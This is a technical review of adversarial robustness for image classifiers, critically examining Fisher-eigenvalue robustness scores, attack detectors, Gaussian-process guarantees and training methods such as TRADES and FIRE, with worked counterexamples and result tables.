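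| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Bayesian network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.57 (HMC) | 1.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.73 (HMC) | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4.23 to 5.25 (three approximate methods) | 4.74 |

At smaller budgets, the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage either. The HMC networks had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave differently. They do not dispute the theorem, only the claim that its protection extends to networks of practical size. The evidence supports their position, and Arce and colleagues agreed a year later that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness.

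A Bayesian classifier might still detect an attack because its predictions become uncertain. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain predictions, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejected the clean images first 12.5%. Their attack used 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to reduce the uncertainty. On MNIST, the three approximate methods scored between 17.5% and 27.3%, which is worse than random. HMC scored 60.2%, better than random, so the paper's statement that every method failed is too strong. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored only 41.3%.

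### Guarantees for Gaussian processes

Gaussian process classifiers make it possible to bound the prediction over a whole region around a test point instead of searching for a successful attack. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, aim to compute the lowest and highest class probability that the classifier gives anywhere in that region. With two labels, if the lowest probability of the predicted label is above ½, no perturbation in the region can change the label.

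The same two numbers also bound the divergence. With two labels, KL(p||q) grows as q moves away from p in either direction, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Suppose the original probability is 0.9 and the bounds are 0.7 and 0.95. The KL is 0.116 at the lower end and 0.021 at the upper end, so no perturbation in the region can produce a divergence above 0.116. A label change would require a divergence of at least 0.368. Unlike ½λε², this limit holds at the full budget and does not depend on the slope at x.

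Blaas and colleagues applied the method to a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, a spam dataset and part of MNIST. They found that more accurate estimates of the posterior tended to give more robust classifiers, as Carbone and colleagues would expect, though the tests were small. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) covers regression as well as classification, compares the guarantees with estimates from attacks, and discusses where those estimates fail.

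In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) derive a bound for the entire input domain rather than for the prediction around one test point. The bound limits an attacker's ability to turn a confidently classified input into a confident mistake, which they consider the main threat. An input that is already close to the decision boundary may still cross it and change label.

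These methods are hard to apply to large image classifiers. Feng and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes need approximate inference for classification and a separate feature extractor for inputs such as images. A bound on the class probability over a region of feature space guarantees anything about pixel perturbations only if one can also bound how far those perturbations move the features.

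## Fisher eigenvalues as a measure of robustness

Proving a bound over a whole region takes a lot of computation, whereas the top eigenvalue λ can be computed from a few gradients at one input, without an attack or a correct label. Several groups have therefore used λ to score the vulnerability of single inputs or whole networks. Rescaling the logits can change λ enormously without changing any decision, so λ cannot be a reliable measure in general. It could still be a useful guide if trained networks differ mainly in ways other than logit scale, which has to be tested experimentally.

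### λ and the shortest fooling perturbation

Zhao and colleagues computed λ for 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then used a binary search over ℓ2 lengths from 0 to 6 to find the shortest perturbation of each image that fooled the network. This length fell roughly linearly as log λ rose. They call the correlation obvious but give no coefficient.

They conclude that λ measures local robustness, but the straight line suggests that it mostly measures confidence. If the quadratic approximation held all the way to the boundary, a confident prediction would change label at a length of about √(2 log 2/λ). Dividing λ by 100 would then multiply the length by ten, which gives a steep curve against log λ. Saturation gives a line instead. Take a two-label classifier whose logit gap falls by s per unit of distance towards the boundary. At distance r the gap is sr, and for a confident prediction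 λ ≈ s²e^(−sr), so

r ≈ (2 log s − log λ)/s.

This is a straight line in log λ as long as s is similar for all inputs.

| Distance to the boundary | λ when s = 5 | λ when s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² |

Within either column, a smaller λ correctly indicates a more distant boundary. This does not hold between columns, because a λ of 0.0045 corresponds to a distance of 1 for the steeper classifier and 1.7 for the other. The scatter plot therefore supports using λ to compare inputs to the same network, but not to compare networks. Even within one network, the probability of the top label might predict the length equally well, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

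### Detecting attacks

An attack that stops near the decision boundary leaves the input where λ is large. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that eigenvalues rise along the direction of an adversarial perturbation and used this to build a detector. They computed the top 20 eigenvalues of G for each image and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to separate attacked images from clean and randomly perturbed ones.

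They measure success by the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random unattacked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table compares the detector with a combination of two existing features, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, existing features | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, existing features |
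|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 96.11 | 82.43 | 80.18 | 76.40 |
| One step towards a wrong label | 98.47 | 95.78 | 93.68 | 94.45 |
| Optimisation-based | 95.67 | 95.35 | 99.45 | 93.77 |
| Iterated FGM | 99.10 | 98.81 | 99.43 | 98.90 |
| OSSA | 93.13 | 85.97 | 98.01 | 93.54 |

The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Detectors trained on one MNIST attack also worked on the other four, with AUCs between 89.47 and 98.57. But the choice of 20 eigenvalues is strange. Both datasets have ten labels, so G has at most nine positive eigenvalues, and the other eleven features can contain only zeros and rounding errors.

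Martin and Elster built their detector on the Fisher matrix of the network's weights. This matrix is far too large to compute in full, so they measured its size in three ways that take less computation: its trace, its value along the gradient of the predicted label's log-probability, and the same value with the gradient scaled to length 1. They attacked the images with a momentum version of the iterated sign method.

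| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | AUC of the three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Fruits-360 | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.82 to 0.86 |

Failed attacks count as attacks in these figures. The network still classified about half of the attacked MNIST images correctly, so the detector was also reacting to harmless perturbations.

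Confidence affects this detector too. To save computation, Martin and Elster sometimes merge all the labels except the predicted one, leaving two with probabilities p and 1 − p. The Fisher matrix for the weights then contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the one for the inputs, so it also shrinks when the network becomes confident. Neither paper compares its detector with the simplest alternative, a threshold on the top probability.

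Neither paper tests the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The logistic classifier with c = 10 suggests that such an attacker could make λ look normal by using twice the minimum perturbation. At distance 1, on the boundary, λ is 25. At distance 2, the classifier gives the wrong label the same probability it originally gave the right one, and λ returns to its starting value of 0.0045.

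A random forest may still detect an attack that goes further past the boundary, because it can also flag unusually small eigenvalues. On MNIST, Bayesian uncertainty alone had an AUC of 25.46 against iterated FGM, so the attacked images generally looked more certain than clean ones, yet the eigenvalue detector still caught them. The attacker would have to aim for typical eigenvalues, for example by adding a penalty to the attack's loss. Feng and colleagues took a similar approach with a Bayesian classifier, first changing its label and then reducing its uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner suggesting that changing the attack's objective can bypass detectors. The AUCs show that eigenvalues reveal ordinary attacks, but they do not establish security against an adaptive one.

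### Average eigenvalues as a score for a network

Zhang and colleagues propose two scores for whole networks. One is the average of λ over a set of inputs, where lower is better, and the other is the average of 1/λ, where higher is better. They present both as diagnostics that don't require running attacks and that complement benchmarks such as RobustBench. Most of their tests use 500 images and compare the scores with the success rates of 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the 20-step Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack.

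Their first test compares an ordinary ResNet18 with one trained on CW examples, both on CIFAR-10. Average λ fell 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82. The CW attack's success rate fell by a similar proportion, from 93.64% to 29.60%. But PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of images, only 13% less than before.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the PGD result to the use of CW in training and emphasise the agreement with CW. The PGD result matters more, however, because the score is supposed to be independent of any attack. Robustness should be judged by the strongest attack, and by that measure the second network remained very vulnerable although its average λ had fallen by two thirds.

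The main comparison covers four architectures on CIFAR-10. These networks appear to be CW-trained, since their λ values match those of CW-trained networks elsewhere in the paper.

| Architecture | Average λ | Average 1/λ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
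| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |

Average λ ranks the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, as more robust than ResNet18, but both attacks, PGD and CW, rank it as less robust, and under PGD it is the most vulnerable of the four networks. Average 1/λ puts the networks in the same order as CW. This match could be a coincidence, because two random orderings of four networks agree one time in 24, and the paper makes four comparisons by testing two scores against two attacks.

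The two scores also disagree when the architecture stays fixed and the dataset changes. For ResNet18, average λ is 5.95 on a set of medical images, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, which makes the medical classifier look by far the most vulnerable. But CW succeeded least often on the medical images, at 37.08%, compared with 62.07% on CIFAR-100 and 95.24% on ImageNet. Average 1/λ again ranks the three classifiers in the same order as CW, but the two do not always agree. On CIFAR-100, average 1/λ is four times as high for ViT-B/16 as for ResNet18, although CW succeeded slightly more often against ViT-B/16.

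The paper claims a strong correlation between its metric and vulnerability, but it gives correlation coefficients only between 1/λ and a gradient-based measure. These range from 0.80 to 0.95. They show that two quantities computed from the same gradients tend to agree, but they involve no attack.

### Why the average of 1/λ is unstable

If every input to VGG16 had the average λ of 0.09, the average of 1/λ would be 11. The reported average, 97,685.6, is nearly 9,000 times higher. Over 500 images, it requires a total of about 49 million, and one image with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ would contribute 50 million. If the gradient of the logit gap at that image has length 1, a gap of about 18 is enough to produce this λ. A single very confident prediction could therefore account for the whole score.

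The logistic classifier shows that 1/λ has little to do with robustness. At c = 10, 1/λ is 220. Doubling all the logits raises it to about 1.2 million without moving the decision boundary. If rounding makes λ exactly zero for even one image, the average of 1/λ is infinite.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements vary accordingly. In their two sets of results for a CW-trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, average λ differs by 6% (0.82 and 0.77), but average 1/λ is 186.46 in the first and 124.61 in the second. In another table, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 scores 1.04, the lowest of the four architectures, compared with 97,685.6 in the table above. The training may have differed, but the score varies by a factor of 94,000, so it is not a stable property of the architecture.

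The median of λ would be less sensitive to extreme inputs. It would still reward saturation.

### Cost, and estimates without gradients

On 500 CIFAR-100 images, computing average λ took about three times as long as running PGD for ResNet18 and about a third longer for ViT-B/16. Average λ therefore didn't save time in these tests, though saving time is one reason to want an attack-free score.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate λ when an evaluator can see only the output probabilities. They perturb the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and use the differences in log-probability to estimate the quadratic form along that line. As in their other random-vector method, they keep the largest value over many directions. Here each direction has as many components as the image, so the estimates are far too low: 0.0056 instead of 5.95 on the medical images, and 0.0032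 instead of 0.73 on CIFAR-100. They point out that the two datasets keep their order, but the difference between them falls from eightfold to less than twofold.

### The architectural ranking and the missing factor of two

Zhang and colleagues also rank the architectures theoretically. They bound λ by a multiple of ‖J‖² and bound ‖J‖ by a combination of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. From this they conclude that DenseNet121 should be the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B/16. In the experiment, however, VGG16 was the most robust by every measure.

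The formulas do not support this ranking. For VGG16 the bound on ‖J‖ is the product of 16 layer norms. For ResNet18 it is a product of 12 factors of the form 1 + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, multiplied by two more norms and by ½. If every norm is 1, the bounds are:

- 1 for VGG16;
- 2,048 for ResNet18;
- about 1.6 × 10⁸ for ViT-B/16;
- about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121.

VGG16 therefore has the lowest bound and should come first, not third. Its bound is also below ResNet18's for any other norm shared by all layers. Real layers have different norms, so the ranking depends on weights that the argument leaves out. In any case, a lower upper bound does not imply a lower λ.

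The first step of the argument relies on the bound λ ≤ max pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)‖J‖², which the three-label example already violated. The bound fails even with two labels. Let the logits be x and −x, and take x = 0, where both probabilities are ½. Then ‖J‖² = 1² + (−1)² = 2, so the bound is ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The difference between the logits is 2x, which has gradient 2, so λ = ¼ × 2² = 1, twice the bound.

Gershgorin's theorem supplies the missing factor. It states that every eigenvalue of a matrix lies close to one of the diagonal entries, no further away than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. In row i of diag(p) − ppᵀ, the diagonal entry is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The other entries are −pᵢpⱼ, and their absolute values also sum to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). No eigenvalue can therefore exceed the largest value of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which gives

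λ ≤ 2 max pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)‖J‖².

Zhang and colleagues prove this corrected version in their appendix. They add that λ reaches the bound when J stretches perturbations most in the direction of the top eigenvector of diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is true for two labels but not in general. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the top eigenvalue of that matrix is 0.407 and Gershgorin's limit is 0.48, so no Jacobian can reach the bound.

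### Eigenvalues of adversarially trained networks

Wei and colleagues measured λ for ResNet18 networks trained in six ways on CIFAR-10. Five of these train on examples from an attack that follows a gradient: PGD; MIFGSM and PIFGSM, which are variants of the sign method; TRADES, which maximises KL divergence; and Wei and colleagues' SPP, which maximises cross-entropy plus KL. The sixth, their SCP, uses the sign of the top eigenvector. The table lists the eigenvalues beside the accuracy of the same kinds of network under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and under ten steps of CW.

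| Training method | Median λ | Inputs with λ ≤ 0.01 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.0287 | 45.03% | 70.47% | 55.25% |
| SPP | 0.1131 | 32.61% | 70.15% | 60.33% |
| PIFGSM | 0.1332 | 33.10% | 64.22% | 48.37% |
| PGD | 0.1438 | 33.96% | 62.37% | 46.20% |
| MIFGSM | 0.2257 | 26.83% | 64.11% | 50.98% |
| TRADES | 0.3011 | 24.36% | 64.93% | 48.74% |

The results give little support for using λ as a robustness score. SCP has both the lowest median λ and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, and the rank correlation between low median λ and high AutoAttack accuracy is 0.6 across the six methods. But this correlation comes entirely from SCP and SPP, and among the other four methods it is −0.4. For example, TRADES has twice the median λ of PGD training but is 2.6 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack. The median for SCP is a quarter of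 that for SPP, yet their AutoAttack accuracies are almost equal and SPP does better under CW.

About a third of the inputs to the PGD-trained network have λ of at most 0.01. For these inputs, the largest KL within the AutoAttack budget is at most 0.00125 under the quadratic approximation. If this approximation were exact, the label could change only when the top two labels had almost equal probabilities. Wei and colleagues do not report how often AutoAttack succeeded on these inputs, which would directly test what a small λ means.

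The network may misclassify some of these inputs, since an image that it confidently gets wrong can also have a very small λ. The PGD-trained network misclassifies 21% of unaltered images, and each of these counts as a failure in the accuracy figures, whatever its λ.

Wei and colleagues interpret SCP's low λ as evidence that training flattens the most sensitive direction. This correctly describes how the prediction responds to tiny perturbations, but the low λ could reflect either flatter logits or just a more confident network. Distinguishing the two would also require reporting the logit gaps and their gradients.

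In an earlier experiment, described in *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components*, Shi, Liao and colleagues (2019) tracked the Frobenius norm of the Fisher matrix G while training a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10. This norm is the square root of the sum of G's squared eigenvalues, and with ten labels it lies between λ and 3λ. Its average over the test set rose sharply as accuracy improved. Under two kinds of adversarial training, it rose to much lower values, and accuracy on unaltered images was also lower.

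From this they argue that networks gain accuracy by relying on a component that makes them vulnerable. They split the KL divergence between a network's predictions for two images with different labels into the quadratic term and a remainder. The quadratic term is supposed to be the non-robust component, because it also determines the effect of small perturbations, and the remainder the robust one.

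The logistic classifier is a counterexample. Suppose two inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each at distance 1 from it. At c = 0.1, the quadratic term accounts for practically all of the KL between their predictions. At c = 10, the KL is 10.0 and the quadratic term is 0.009, less than 0.1% of the total. The rest, which Shi and colleagues call the robust component, has grown from almost none of the KL to almost all of it, but the robust radius is 1 in both cases. The measurements still show that adversarial training and a smaller Fisher matrix went together in this network, but not that the smaller matrix caused the robustness.

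### Lipschitz constants, CLEVER scores and certified radii

Other measures of robustness also use gradients or the classifier's behaviour near an input. Only some guarantee that no perturbation within a budget changes the label.

| Measure | What it uses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Gradients and probabilities at x | No |
| Gradient norm | Gradient at x | No |
| CLEVER score | Largest gradient norm at sampled points near x | No |
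| Proven Lipschitz bound | Upper limit on ‖J‖ throughout a ball around x | Yes, within that ball |
| Randomised smoothing | Predicted labels for many noisy copies of x | Yes, for the smoothed classifier, with high probability |

If the logits have Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε moves them by at most Lε and changes the gap between any two of them by at most √2Lε. If the top two logits differ by g, the label cannot change as long as ε is below g/(√2L). In the logistic example at c = 10, L is 7.07, and this bound equals the robust radius of 1.

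The corrected bound on λ allows a similar guarantee in terms of Fisher-Rao distance. Wherever ‖J‖ is at most L, λ is at most L²/2, so the output can move by at most εL/√2. For the same classifier, this guarantees a radius of only 0.31, because saturation limits the distance to a tie to π/2 however large the logit gap is. At c = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.96, compared with 1 when the Lipschitz bound is used directly. Converting a Lipschitz bound into a Fisher bound therefore weakens it most for confident predictions.

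Zhang and colleagues' Lipschitz figures are not guarantees. They compute them from the gradient at x instead of the maximum over a region, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, while a guarantee requires an upper bound. For CLEVER, they sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 and take the largest gradient norm, which covers more of the neighbourhood but can still miss the steepest part. In the earlier ReLU example, samples along the given direction within 0.1 of the input would all miss the kink, giving an estimated radius of 4 instead of 0.195.

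Both measures describe how steep the classifier is, but not how far the logits have to move. Estimating a radius requires dividing the logit gap by the gradient norm. Zhang and colleagues compare only the norms, so their Lipschitz and CLEVER figures also change when the logits are rescaled. These figures rank the four architectures in the same order as average λ, with ViT-B/16 ahead of ResNet18.

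Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any gradients. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes a vote on the predicted labels. If the most common label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network, and it is probabilistic because p_A and p_B are estimates from a finite number of votes.

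Zhang and colleagues claim that the expected value of this radius is at most √(2π)σ²√λ/4. If that were true, a small λ would imply a small certified radius, the opposite of what they assume in their scores. The logistic classifier at c = 10 is a counterexample. With σ = 0.25, the noise changes the label only when it moves the input four standard deviations towards the boundary, so the certified radius is (0.25/2) × (4 + 4) = 1, whereas the claimed bound is 0.0026.

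The derivation is wrong because it changes the meaning of p_A and p_B. In the smoothing formula, they are the probabilities of two different labels under noise, but the proof uses them for the probabilities of one label before and after a perturbation. The difference between these last two probabilities is small exactly when the classifier is stable.

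## Training classifiers against divergence attacks

A network whose λ falls during training may have become more robust or merely more confident, depending partly on what the training penalises. One strategy is to run the attack during training, finding the perturbation within the budget that changes the output most and then adjusting the weights to reduce the divergence it causes. The other is to penalise the local approximation at x, for example through λ itself, which avoids the search.

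The logistic classifier shows how the two strategies differ. The input lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary, and c is the gap between its two logits. A budget of 1.2 is enough to change the label for every value of c.

| c | Loss on the correct label | λ | Largest KL within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.407 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0045 | 2.126 |

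Raising c from 3 to 10 reduces both the loss and λ. Training that minimises the loss plus a multiple of λ can therefore reduce its objective by saturating the outputs without moving the boundary. The largest KL rises over the same range, and beyond c = 10 it grows by about 0.2 per unit of c. A penalty on the finite divergence therefore discourages saturation when the boundary lies within the budget and the search finds a perturbation that crosses it.

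### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES, the best-known method that trains on the finite divergence, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They begin with a two-label classifier whose score f(x) is positive for one label and negative for the other. Its natural error is the share of unaltered inputs it gets wrong. Its boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The two add up to the robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can obtain a wrong label.

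Reducing either the natural error or the robust error can increase the other. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always returns the same label has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because perturbing an input never changes its output.

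Neither error is differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues replace them with an upper bound:

robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + E[max φ(βf(x)f(x + δ))].

Here φ is a decreasing loss function that is at least 1 at zero, such as the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms. The excess loss is the classifier's average loss minus the lowest achievable average, and ψ⁻¹ converts it into a limit on excess natural error. The last term is never smaller than the boundary error, for any positive β. If some δ in the budget takes x across the boundary, f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least 1. Otherwise φ is at least 0.

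For more than two labels, TRADES minimises

−log p_y + β · max KL(p||q),

where p is the output at x, q is the output at x + δ, and the maximum runs over the budget. This extension is a heuristic, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem does not cover it. Their own formula has the cross-entropy between p and q in place of the KL, which later papers use. Both have the same worst δ, but minimising the cross-entropy also lowers the entropy of p and so rewards confidence.

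The KL term needs no label, so TRADES can use unlabelled images, as virtual adversarial training (VAT) does. The two methods differ mainly in how they search for the perturbation. VAT usually takes one power-iteration step, whereas TRADES takes ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 from a slightly perturbed start. The extra steps add a lot of computation, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

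The weight β sets the balance between the two kinds of error. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
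| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 gains 6.0 points under attack but loses 5.3 on unaltered images. On MNIST, the drop on unaltered images is negligible.

Adding steps to one attack does not replace testing with a different loss. With β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Running 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's accuracy only to 56.43%, but when Picot and colleagues retrained TRADES with its official code, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 52.12%.

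TRADES also did well against attacks its designers did not choose. In a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, organisers tested the defences against the five best untargeted attacks entered. The TRADES entry came first, and fooling it took perturbations 11.41% larger on average than fooling the runner-up.

Wu and colleagues found that robustness levelled off above a weight of 9, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling. They argue that the KL term is hard to minimise, but easier for networks with higher-entropy outputs. They prove that if two binary classifiers make the same decisions throughout the budget and an attack succeeds, the one with higher entropy has the lower KL.

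The theorem is correct but has little bearing on robustness, since it compares networks that are equally robust by assumption. Shrinking the logits has the same effect. In the logistic example, reducing c from 10 to 1 lowers the largest KL from 2.126 to 0.162 without moving the boundary. The first term of the TRADES loss limits this shrinkage by penalising low confidence on unaltered images. Experiments on ResNet-18 provide better evidence for the proposal, since adding a reward for entropy improved on TRADES under AutoAttack.

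### Which loss the search should maximise

TRADES uses the KL in both its inner loss, which chooses the perturbation, and its outer loss, which updates the weights. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied the two losses separately in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They compared three inner losses: cross-entropy with the correct label, KL, and the margin, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. The outer loss was either that of TRADES or the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image.

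The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The weak attack takes 40 PGD steps on the margin, and the strong attack combines AutoAttack components with a search that targets each wrong label. The last column is for networks also trained on 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Outer loss | Inner loss | Unaltered | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strong attack, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
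| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Ordinary | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| Ordinary | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

Under the TRADES outer loss, cross-entropy was the better inner loss without the extra images, and KL was better with them. Both differences were below one percentage point. Ten runs of the ordinary baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, so neither result settles which inner loss is better.

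With the ordinary outer loss, switching the search from cross-entropy to KL lowered performance by 2.3 points. This is probably because the KL search doesn't use the correct label, so when the network misclassifies a training image, the search may correct the mistake.

With the ordinary outer loss, margin training had the best result under the weak attack but lost 5.9 points under the strong one, and 6.35 with the extra images. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking, meaning that the networks had learned to defeat searches like the one used in training without becoming as robust as their results under the weak attack suggested. The KL search is less prone to this, but a weak KL search can also cause it. Gowal and colleagues report that training with fewer than seven PGD steps often produces masked gradients unless special care is taken.

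Even the advantage of the TRADES outer loss is small. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 reached 51.81% accuracy under the strong attack, whose budget was still 8/255. TRADES reached 51.91%, with slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images. Without extra data, most of the benefit of TRADES could come from a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

### Fisher-Rao distance in place of KL

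Picot and colleagues keep the structure of TRADES and change the divergence. Their method, FIRE, minimises

−log p_y + β · max d²,

where d is the Fisher-Rao distance between the outputs at x and x + δ. PGD searches the whole budget for the perturbation, so the method does not rely on the local approximation.

They compared FIRE with TRADES on the same networks and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracies are in per cent, and the ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

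| Dataset | Unaltered, TRADES | Unaltered, FIRE | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, FIRE | Training time, TRADES | Training time, FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.27 | 99.22 | 94.27 | 94.44 | 2h22 | 2h06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.84 | 85.98 | 50.47 | 51.45 | 13h49 | 11h00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.62 | 61.03 | 25.89 | 26.42 | 13h49 | 11h10 |

FIRE was slightly more robust than TRADES on all three datasets and took about 20% less time on the two CIFAR datasets. But the comparison does not isolate the choice of divergence, because FIRE used β = 12 and TRADES used β = 6. For small perturbations, d² is about twice the KL divergence, so FIRE's penalty was about four times as strong. A fair test would tune both weights or match their local strength. The result also depends on the training settings. TRADES with its official code reached 52.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than FIRE, though its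 accuracy on unaltered images was 1.2 points lower.

Picot and colleagues also make a theoretical case for FIRE, using logistic regression on two overlapping Gaussian classes. The most accurate classifier gets 78.4% of unaltered inputs right but only 18.3% under attack. The most robust one gets 60.8% of unaltered inputs right and 30.9% under attack. Varying β in FIRE produced all the best compromises between these extremes, whereas TRADES missed some. The evidence is a numerical experiment with one pair of Gaussian distributions, although the paper's introduction calls it a proof.

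### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

Training could penalise the local approximation directly by minimising the ordinary loss plus μλ, where μ is the penalty's weight. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) start from this idea in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, but consider it impractical because G is huge and λ has no explicit formula. Saturation is a more serious problem than these two obstacles, which can both be overcome. The K × K matrix gives the top eigenvector v from one backward pass per label. If the top eigenvalue is distinct, a small change to the classifier's weights affects λ as if v stayed fixed, so training can differentiate vᵀGv with v held fixed.

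Shen and colleagues arrive at a different penalty. They write G = PᵀSP, where P is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the input and S is the Fisher matrix with respect to the probabilities themselves. They then drop P and replace the top eigenvalue of S with its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. The loss becomes

−log p_y + μ Σ 1/pᵢ.

This takes almost no extra computation, because the new term uses only the outputs. But dropping P removes everything that depends on how the input affects the prediction. With two labels, λ is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit gap, while the new penalty is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the penalty rises with confidence as λ falls. The penalty prevents saturation but does not suppress the eigenvalue. In the logistic example, it is 5.1 at c = 1 and about 22,000 at c = 10, where λ is tiny.

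This training flattens the classifier's outputs. With ten labels and μ = 0.02, a value used in the paper's experiments, the loss on an image is lowest when the correct label has a probability of about 0.31 and each other label about 0.08. Shen and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which trains on softened labels, and argue that low confidence does no harm as long as the correct label remains the most probable.

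On MNIST, the penalty reduced OSSA's fooling rate to below 10% for perturbations of ℓ2 length 6, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images. Three other one-step attacks still fooled the network more than 60% of the time at that length. This suggests that part of the protection is specific to OSSA. When the nine wrong labels are about equally likely, the eigenvector that OSSA follows may not point towards any of them.

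Tests with nine further settings of standard attacks suggest that the training helps modestly. The average perturbation needed to change the label grew by 24% to 73%. For PGD with a random start, it rose from 0.073 to 0.110 in ℓ∞. By comparison, a TRADES network classified 95.6% of MNIST images correctly under 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3, nearly three times 0.110.

### Partial isometry

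Instead of making λ as small as possible, training can aim for a fixed value. This is the idea behind a partial isometry, the target that Shi Garrier (2024) uses. A network is a partial isometry at x, up to scale, if all K − 1 positive eigenvalues of G equal the same constant s². A step of length r across the leaves then moves the output by sr in Fisher-Rao distance to first order, whichever such direction it takes. One possible penalty is

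Σ (λᵢ − s²)²,

with the sum over the K − 1 largest eigenvalues of G. The small K × K matrix supplies all of them, so each image needs K backward passes, and training must then differentiate through the result.

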